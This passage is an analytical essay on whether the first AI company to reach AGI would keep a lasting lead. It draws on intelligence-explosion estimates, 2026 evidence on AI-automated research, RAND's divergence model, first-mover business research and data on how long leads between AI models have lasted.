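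Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guess there is about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Their model's inputs include how much automation speeds up research at first, how far software is from its limits, and how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

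An explosion wouldn't necessarily make a lead permanent. Suppose, in the accelerating example, that a rival automates its research six months after the leader and then follows the same path. At month six the leader's software is twice as good as the rival's. By month 24 the leader has completed seven doublings and the rival four, so the leader's software is eight times as good, but the rival is still only six months behind. If software reached its limit after seven doublings, the rival would catch up six months later. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to use its large but temporary advantage to get something the rival couldn't get later, such as most of the world's chips.

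Critics of the argument point out that AIs doing research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them, so a million of them sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Eth and Davidson reply, in their summary of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Experiments could therefore keep getting faster.

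This answers only part of the objection, because the results of a low-compute experiment on a small model may not hold for a large one. In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which a group of Claude agents worked on the problem of whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

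Any slow step that remains also limits the whole process. If AI makes nine tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times as fast, however good the AI gets. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Code review is already such a step at Anthropic, where staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

Rivals could also close the gap by imitation, even if an intelligence explosion happened. A rival that learns what a discovery was doesn't have to repeat the work, and ideas spread between companies much more easily than computing hardware. But automation might make secrets easier to keep, because a company whose research is done mostly by AI has fewer employees who could take what they know to a competitor.

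*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a disagreement among experts about automating AI research. Some expect full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others see AI research tools as an ordinary extension of the software that researchers already use.

### The evidence from 2026

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the real figure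 was somewhat lower.

The gains are largest where someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. Eleven months later Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Real training runs have not sped up nearly that much, and Anthropic warns against reading the result that way.

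Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model from the previous November. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so letting a model decide in the researcher's place would usually have led to a worse choice.

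*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Anthropic published these figures days after it confidentially filed to sell shares. The company did not respond to questions about criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do. It later made stronger claims in its amended prospectus, but based them partly on models it hadn't finished.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its newest models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing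 power and investment.

Seven weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

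Both statements could be true. If AI research is getting harder, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design and train its successors, while Eth and Davidson mean AI that does this alone.

The best sign of a real acceleration comes from OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

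Something changed at OpenAI in 2026, but it is unclear from the record how much of the change came from AI doing research. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it expects the largest effects to come later. In a statement reprinted by Anthropic's Clark, chief scientists and founders from several leading companies acknowledged that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".

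Even a large acceleration in AI progress would be weak evidence about who wins, because the leader extends its lead only if it gains more from its AI than its rivals gain from theirs.

### Customers, data and computing power

A company with more users sees more of the tasks people want done and more of the ways its models fail. It can use this data to train a better model, which attracts more users. But each new example adds less as the data accumulates, since the millionth example of a common mistake teaches a model very little. Many business customers also don't want AI companies to train on their work. And a developer can learn a lot from its own engineers, even if it has few customers. Anthropic tracks how often its staff have to correct Claude, and found that Claude's success rate on their most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

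Money may do more to make a lead permanent than AI's ability to do research. A company with a better model earns more and buys more chips, which it can use to train an even better model and serve more customers. This loop would work even if AI never did any research.

But a company has to keep buying chips to keep its lead in them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If a company owned 40% of it today and bought nothing more, it would own 20% in seven months and 10% in 14. A company that is behind can therefore catch up by getting a large share of the new chips, without taking any that the leader already owns.

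A company that is behind also doesn't need to earn the money before spending it. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending on data centers, as *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports. Companies are spending money that they expect future AI to earn. Investors who share that expectation can fund a company that is behind, as they have funded xAI. If those investors decided that only the leader had a chance, they would make the loop much stronger, because the leader would get their money as well as its customers'.

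### RAND's model

Sytsma's RAND report combines research, use and income in one model, which tracks the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware between a leading bloc of countries and a following one. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's amount to the follower's, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. A prime marks how fast a gap changes per year.

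Technology: Δx′ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Deployment: Δz′ = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Hardware: Δh′ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | Gap in the quality of technology | |
| Δz | Gap in how much AI the blocs try to put to work | |
| Δh | Gap in hardware to run AI on | |
| Δy | Gap in income per person | |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
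| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
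| μ | How strongly higher income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

In the first equation, the leader's technology pulls ahead because of its head start and because it learns from using AI. The leader learns only from AI that is running, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. When λx is negative, imitation narrows the technology gap, while a positive λx represents an intelligence explosion.

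The income gap is Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz), where Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital (such as factories and machines) per person and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If capital moves quickly to wherever it earns the most, the formula simplifies to Δx + Δz in the benchmark case where capital costs the same in both blocs.

When the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and imitation is working against the leader (λx and λz are both negative), the gaps still grow if βρ is greater than λxλz. Here βρ is the strength of the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use, and λxλz is the strength of the forces that let the follower catch up.

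In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, a lead in technology widens the lead in deployment, and vice versa. The strengths of these two effects, β and ρ, are both 0.9, while the two λs, which measure how imitation changes each gap, are both −0.2. The gaps grow because the product of β and ρ (0.81) is greater than the product of the λs (0.04). If both gaps start at 0.5, meaning the leader is about 65% ahead in each, imitation at first reduces each gap by 0.10 a year, but the feedback loop adds 0.45.

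In the "scaling wall" case, larger models no longer improve much on smaller ones. With β at 0.05, ρ at 0.1 and both λs at −0.25, the product of β and ρ is 0.005, which is less than the 0.0625 product of the two λs, so the gaps close. From the same starting point, imitation reduces each gap by 0.125 a year, while the loop adds only 0.025 a year to the technology gap and 0.05 to the deployment gap.

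A hardware shortage can let a follower catch up when it would otherwise fall further behind, because the leader has to earn money and build data centers before it can learn from wider use. If hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, the gaps grow only when βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ). Sytsma's "stable gap" case, with β at 0.2 and ρ at 0.4, would diverge if hardware were plentiful (0.08 against 0.0225). With scarce hardware, the gaps close (0.01 against 0.015), though at these values they would take about 30 years to halve. The flywheel case, in which the leader learns a great deal from each new data center, diverges even with scarce hardware (0.09 against 0.02).

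### What 4,000 simulations can tell us

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital moved either quickly or slowly. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but income gap is under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
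|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Across all the combinations, the gaps closed in about 20 to 24% of runs, and the leader became a hundred times as rich per person in 39 to 62%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed, because that depends on the feedback. In the runs where the gaps grew more slowly, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma still counts these leads as decisive economic advantages because the gap would keep growing.

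These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew every value evenly from a wide range, and some of the ranges are close to guesses. The range for λx matters most. An even draw from −0.30 to 0.50 is positive five times out of eight, and with these ranges a positive λx is enough to make the gaps grow whatever the other values are. So most of the divergence follows from the choice of range. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. In another 80 the gap came from reinvesting income in hardware, and in only two did it come from the flywheel alone.

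Sytsma based the top of that range on Eth and Davidson's work. Software efficiency doubles about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Automation might make this growth four times as fast, adding three times the current rate. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after rivals imitate it. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. If only a twentieth remained, the top of the range would be about 0.1, and λx would be positive in a quarter of draws.

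The calculation has another weakness. A leader that moves four times as fast as its rival pulls ahead by the same amount every year, whereas a positive λx means that the leader pulls ahead by more each year as the gap widens. The model also assumes that imitation gets no easier as the gap grows, though a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma acknowledges that allowing for this would make divergence less common and turn runaway gaps into very large but finite ones.

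The results are also hard to apply to companies. Two companies in San Francisco can hire each other's staff and rent computers from the same suppliers, so imitation is probably much faster between them than between rival blocs. But companies can also reinvest far more heavily. The highest μ in the simulations represents a bloc that spends about 10% of its output on AI hardware, a level Sytsma compares to wartime mobilization. Anthropic has committed about eleven times its annualized revenue to computing power and infrastructure. So imitation, which closes gaps, and reinvestment, one of the forces that widen them, are both stronger between companies, and we can't determine from the model which would have the larger effect.

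### Holding rivals back

A leader could also try to slow its rivals. It could keep its best models and discoveries secret, buy up scarce chips, or ask the government for rules that only it can meet. In RAND's terms, secrecy moves λx and λz closer to zero, and this can have a large effect because the condition multiplies them together. In the scaling wall case their product is 0.0625, and if the leader halved both, it would fall to about 0.016. A loop with a βρ of 0.03, which would previously have let the gaps close, would then make them grow, even though the leader's own technology had not improved.

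Sytsma didn't simulate a leader doing this, but did simulate a follower acting against the leader. Once the leader is five times as rich as the follower, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supply chains needed to make more. When AI didn't speed up its own development, medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. When it did, causing an intelligence explosion, the same restrictions worked only 6.2% of the time, and the strongest ones only 11.5%. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, but strong restrictions still failed about three times out of four in an intelligence explosion. Keeping the leader out of foreign markets was much less effective, with or without an intelligence explosion.

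A company has fewer tools for keeping a lead than a bloc of countries does. It can't impose export controls, and a chipmaker has little reason to sell to only one customer. Competition law might stop it from buying its rivals or shutting them out of the market. Government restrictions on who can use a model don't always help the leader. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order may have made the models harder for foreign rivals to study, but it also took away customers and didn't slow OpenAI or Google.

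A company willing to break the law might use a model that is good at finding security flaws to hack its rivals and try to sabotage their training runs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a program for fixing such flaws. But hacking could also end a lead, because a follower that broke into the leader's computers could copy the trained model and catch up in an afternoon. The leader has much less to gain by stealing from companies that are behind it.

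## What business research shows about being first

Since the 1970s, management and marketing researchers have studied whether the first company in a new market does better than those that follow. Most of their evidence comes from products like razors, diapers and copying machines, which can't improve themselves, so the research can't settle what would happen with AGI. But it does test the commercial version of the belief, which people once held just as firmly about ordinary markets. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that in the 1970s and early 1980s business schools taught companies to be first and entrepreneurs followed the advice "as gospel".

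### Why going first can help or hurt

In 1986, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery argued at Stanford about what a first-mover advantage was. Lieberman then asked colleagues elsewhere, and their answers varied even more. The two published their own answer in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), which traces such advantages to three causes.

The first company in a market can gain a technological lead because it has more time to learn how to make the product and may be able to protect what it knows with patents or secrecy. It can also take scarce assets that later companies will need, such as the best locations or suppliers. Its customers may find it expensive to switch because they have trained their staff on its product or bought software that works only with it. In AI, the equivalents are unpublished research, contracts for chips, and business customers who have built their work around one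 model.

Followers have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer, often cheaply. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery, cites the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. Imitators duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. Followers can also wait to see which technology works and what customers want. If the technology then changes, they can start with the new one. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, pioneered the minicomputer and did very well until personal computers arrived.

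The pioneer may also be slow to respond. It has paid for equipment that suits the old product, and it may not want to launch a new product that takes sales from the old one.

### How failed pioneers disappear from the data

Early studies found that pioneers did very well. Robinson and Fornell (1985) studied 371 sellers of consumer goods in PIMS, a database in which businesses described themselves. Pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants.

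Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that the database included only businesses that had survived. It also relied on one person at each business to say whether the business had been "one of the pioneers", and at 52% of the businesses that person said yes.

Surveying only the companies that survived can make pioneers appear to have an advantage when they have none. Suppose ten companies each open a new market, and ten more follow them. Five of the pioneers fail, so their market share is zero. The other five have 20% each, so the ten pioneers average 10%. All ten followers survive, five with 15% and five with 5%, so they also average 10%. But a survey of the survivors would show pioneers averaging 20% and followers averaging 10%.

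Suppose the five stronger followers think of themselves as pioneers because the companies they followed are gone. The survey would show ten pioneers averaging 17.5% and five followers with 5%. Going first would seem to make a company more than three times as successful.

Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both problems by reading what people had written while each market was new. They took usable information from 450 articles and 125 books. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine described Howard Johnson's as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants. A reader today would probably guess that description referred to McDonald's.

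The study covered 50 product categories, but its main figures come from 36. The other 14, including soap and flour, were too old for the researchers to identify the first seller. The table compares the first company to sell each product with the early leader, the company with the largest share when the market began to grow.

| | Failed | Average market share | Leading the market at the time of the study |
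|---|---|---|---|
| First company to sell | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leader | 8% | 28% | 53% |

Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, but only five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. The pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%. Golder and Tellis found an average of 10% when they included the failures, compared with roughly 30% in earlier studies. They concluded that leaving out failed pioneers explained about half of the difference, and thought the rest probably came from earlier studies calling the wrong companies pioneers.

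Seven of the study's 36 markets had famous pioneers, and another 12 came from a list of brands that had led their markets in 1923. The sample therefore wasn't picked from markets where pioneers did badly. Of the 25 brands on the full list, 19 still led their markets in 1983. The list covered unusually stable markets, so it shows that some leads last for decades but not how often they do. The leaders were rarely the first to enter, though. Gillette, one of those leaders, began selling safety razors 27 years after a company called Star.

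The belief about AGI combines two claims, that the first company will take the lead and that the lead will last. Golder and Tellis's results are much stronger evidence against the first claim than against the second.

Golder and Tellis's comparison also has weaknesses. Early leaders are by definition companies that were already succeeding, so we would expect them to do better than pioneers. A company also can't simply decide to enter a market as its early leader. Golder and Tellis don't give a failure rate for ordinary followers, so it is hard to know how bad the pioneers' 47% failure rate is. They mention a consulting firm's estimate that 33 to 35% of new products fail, which would make pioneering riskier than launching an ordinary product, but not enormously so.

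The results also depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines because 3M was selling its Thermofax nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, replied that the Thermofax needed coated paper, so Xerox could count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if researchers can keep narrowing the category, they can call every successful company the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against the theory.

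### Market share, profit and time

In their 1998 review, Lieberman and Montgomery concluded that the order of entry affects performance, especially market share. But the effect varies a great deal between products, fades over time, and is weaker than the effects of price and advertising. A follower can therefore overtake a pioneer by outspending it. Followers do better if they enter soon, because a pioneer gains a larger advantage the longer it has no competitors.

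In *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (1997), Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon tested how much findings depended on four research choices that might favor pioneers: measuring success by market share, picking industries where pioneers were likely to do well, ignoring differences in companies' abilities, and leaving out companies that had failed. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, a test that made all four choices had a 99% chance of finding an advantage for pioneers, compared with 8% for a test that made none of them.

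Measuring success by market share made the most obvious difference. VanderWerf and Mahon didn't find a significant effect from leaving out failed companies. This weakens Golder and Tellis's explanation, but the bias still appears in their own data, where counting the failures cut the pioneers' average share from 19% to 10%. Lieberman still considers the problem unsolved. "On balance, first-movers don't do well," he told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026, explaining that so many of them go away and researchers never see them.

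Market share is also a poor measure of what a company gains by being first. The first company to sell something has the whole market until a second one arrives, whether or not it makes any money. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for their first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their costs were higher in the long run. Investors might be very happy with 12 years of higher profits, but that isn't a permanent advantage.

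Being first can help even when a product is easy to copy. Richard Makadok studied money market funds, which almost any financial company can copy, and found that the first fund of a new type had an average market share of 29.2%, the second 19.2%, and the third 5.7%. So AI companies may still benefit from being first, even though they can copy each other.

Competitors also enter new markets much sooner than they once did. Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort studied 46 major product innovations and found that around 1900 the first competitor took nearly 33 years to arrive. For innovations between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years.

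### Calm and rough markets

In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla suggested that studies of first movers disagree so much because the benefit of being first depends on how fast the technology and the market are changing. A single company can rarely control either pace. Zawya's *First mover truths* (2005) sets out the four situations they identified.

| | The market grows slowly | The market grows quickly |
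|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | A lasting advantage is most likely (Hoover's vacuum cleaners) | A lasting advantage is possible for a company with strong resources (Sony's Walkman) |
| **Technology changes quickly** | Any advantage is unlikely, and the pioneer needs a lot of money to survive the wait | The pioneer is highly vulnerable and may have only a brief advantage (Netscape's web browser) |

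Hoover had time to build its position because households were slow to buy its product. It sold its first upright vacuum cleaner in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than 5% of households had bought one. Netscape's shareholders made enormous gains for a short time before Microsoft overtook the company.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which company was first. The article calls Sony a first mover in personal stereos and Gillette one in safety razors, but Golder and Tellis list both as followers. They report that Panasonic sold a personal stereo nine years before the Walkman. If they are right, Sony's 48% market share a decade after the Walkman's launch shows how well a follower can do with good designers and a strong brand.

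AI seems to belong in the same category as Netscape, because Anthropic's annualized revenue rose nearly ninefold in ten months of 2026 and the models are improving quickly. Suarez and Lanzolla's scheme therefore predicts that an AI pioneer will make a lot of money for a while and then have trouble keeping its position.

AI's situation is arguably closer to Sony's. Suarez and Lanzolla distinguish technologies that improve step by step, such as computer processors, from those that break with the past, as digital cameras did. If better AI models mostly come from using the same methods with more chips, the companies that are good at this now may stay good at it, but a newcomer has a better chance if progress comes from a new kind of model.

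Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, tested the scheme on 65 European mobile phone companies in 19 national markets from 1998 to 2008. The industry's move from second-generation to third-generation networks during those years reduced first movers' market share and profitability. Fast market growth also reduced their share, since followers could sign up new customers without taking any from the first mover.

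*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which uses data on 36 product categories, finds that pioneers do better where customers value variety and worse where they care most about quality. Pioneers also have smaller market shares and fail more often where later entrants can use better technology. Both findings count against AI pioneers, because most buyers of AI want a more capable model and each new model can use better chips and methods than the last. The findings would matter less if AI companies came to specialize in different kinds of work, as Sutskever expects.

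### Networks and standards

In 1998 Lieberman and Montgomery added a fourth cause of first-mover advantage to their original three, which is that some products become more useful as more people use them. A social network, for example, is much better when a person's friends are already there. The first company in such a market has the first chance to build a large group of users, and its product may become the standard that competitors have to match.

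Even in markets with network effects, pioneers don't always do better. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were all followers. In a 2004 study of 45 office products and consumer durables, Raji Srinivasan and colleagues found that pioneers generally survived for less time when network effects were strong. Customers may wait to see which product becomes the standard, and a pioneer that guesses wrong finds it hard to change. But network effects helped pioneers with radical or technologically advanced products, and they helped large pioneers more than small ones.

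Compatibility also affects whether pioneers survive. A later study found that strong network effects improve pioneers' chances of survival when products work with earlier generations but not with competitors' products, and reduce them when products work with competitors' products but not with earlier generations. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of CBS's color television system, which couldn't show existing black-and-white programs and failed, while RCA's compatible system succeeded. Golder and Tellis count RCA as the pioneer in color television and one of only four pioneers that still led their markets, so counting CBS as first would leave only three.

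AI is radical and technologically advanced, but its network effects look fairly weak. A chatbot user gains little from other people using the same chatbot, apart from what the company learns from them. Customers can also give much the same instructions to a rival's model. Network effects might be stronger in the products around a model, for example if one company's AI agents worked better with each other than with other companies' agents.

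### Whether any of this applies to AGI

People who believe the first company to reach AGI will win can reply that AGI, unlike a razor, might speed up the research that produces its successor. If it does, its maker might keep the lead that pioneers usually lose. These believers can at least name a cause for the advantage they expect, which Lieberman and Montgomery ask of anyone who claims one.

Samsung may be the closest precedent in this research. Computer memory chips come in generations, and the first company to sell a new generation earns high profits before competitors arrive. Samsung used these profits to be first with the next generation, and kept its lead for several generations. But this worked because each generation was a better version of the same product, and Samsung still had to keep investing and winning.

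Skeptics can answer that pioneers have often had a reason to think the usual rules didn't apply to them. Internet companies and their investors raced to be first in the 1990s, but being first didn't help most of the companies. Lieberman and Montgomery write that those in the race gave little thought to what would protect a lead or how long it would last.

People also seem to believe in first-mover advantage regardless of the evidence. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) cites a survey of managers in nine countries, who generally thought being first was an advantage, though managers in Asia and in service industries were less sure. The paper calls it a puzzle that practitioners so readily accept an idea that researchers find questionable.

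Self-improvement is a better reason than most to expect the first company to win, because it would weaken some of the things that usually defeat pioneers. A company with AGI could explore many new technologies at once, so a newcomer would be less likely to find the next one first. The company would also face less uncertainty if its AI could predict which approaches would work. Rivals could still copy its discoveries cheaply unless it kept them secret.

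AGI wouldn't necessarily stop a leading company from being slow to change, either. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. If a much better kind of chip appeared, a newcomer could buy it while Anthropic was still paying for the old ones.

How long a lead lasts may matter more than any of this. In the 16 postwar markets that Golder and Tellis examined, pioneers typically led for only five years. That is short for a consumer product, but an intelligence explosion might take months. A company could therefore have an ordinary lead, which competitors would have closed in any other industry, and still have time to make it permanent. For that to happen, the explosion would have to come before the lead ran out. The history of consumer products can't show whether it would, because nothing in that history moved so fast.

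It is also unclear what being first would mean. Golder and Tellis separate the first company to develop a working model from the first to sell the product. The difference could matter for AGI, since a company might use it privately for research long before offering it to customers. The Xerox problem could also arise, because people already disagree about whether AGI exists. Whichever company eventually dominates could say that it built the first real AGI and that earlier systems didn't count, so the belief that the first company wins would look true whatever happened.

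The research provides little evidence about the strategic and custodial versions of the belief, because it measures market share, profit and survival among companies that obey the same laws.

Even for the commercial version of the belief, a low success rate doesn't prove that going first is foolish. Golder and Tellis suggest that companies may rush because dominating a market is so lucrative that even a small chance of it is worth the risk. An 11% chance of a prize worth trillions of dollars would be very valuable. But a company deciding whether to hurry needs to know how much coming first instead of second would improve its chance, which their figures don't measure.

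Lieberman thinks giant companies should usually follow quickly once a pioneer has paid to create the market, while a small startup has little choice but to go first, at least in some niche. He doesn't advise any company to be late. This fits both Pichai's view that Google doesn't always have to be first and Zuckerberg's fear of arriving too late. A company could accept both views and still spend enormous sums on AI, but it would have less reason to skip safety tests to finish a few weeks ahead.

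## How long leads between AI companies have lasted

In the postwar consumer markets that Golder and Tellis studied, pioneers typically led for five years. In AI, no model since GPT-4 has led the field for as long as 100 days. By most measures, the best downloadable models are three to seven months behind the best that companies sell. But these AI figures cover only models the public can use, and companies don't release everything they have.

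### Measuring a lag in days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Raschka counts the days from when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's developer published its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the best open-weight model, on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

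A lag measured this way is always smallest on release day. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models show no steady trend, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. In June, Dborin, in *Prediction*, extended a downward trend in the lag on one index, which put it at zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin also found that the lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months, which was the better guide.

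A constant lag in time can hide a growing gap in capability. On December 3 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, so a lag of 93 days amounted to 31 points. If the leaders speed up, the same lag will amount to more points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, its estimated lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

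The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

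Open-weight models trail closed ones by more on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more than others. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, rebuilt its index so that 60% came from tests with private questions or answers, and the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12. The real lag is therefore probably longer than 93 days.

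### Who has been in front since 2023

Ranking models over several years is difficult, because old tests become too easy and few models take all the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how researchers can put every model on one scale by using the results of models that took several tests to work out how hard each test is compared with the others. Epoch AI does this with more than 50 tests, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150.

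On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but OpenAI was often replacing its own model. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and counts consecutive models from the same company as one lead. It leaves out the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when no model led for as long as two months.

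| Company | Leading models | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 |
| OpenAI | o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | June to November 2025 | 161 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November to December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro and three successors | December 2025 to at least June 2026 | 180 or more |

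By this count OpenAI led for about three quarters of the time from March 2023 to June 2026. But Epoch AI counts any difference in score as a lead, even one too small to show which model is better. In June, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Small revisions to the scores can also change who led. In Epoch AI's May estimates, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led for two weeks in February and March, but in the June estimates the model never led.

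Users only slightly prefer one leading company's model to another's. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of each other in March. A 22-point lead means people prefer the top model's answer to the fourth's about 53% of the time. The average first-place model stays there for about 35 days, according to Aigazine, and most drop out of the top five within five months.

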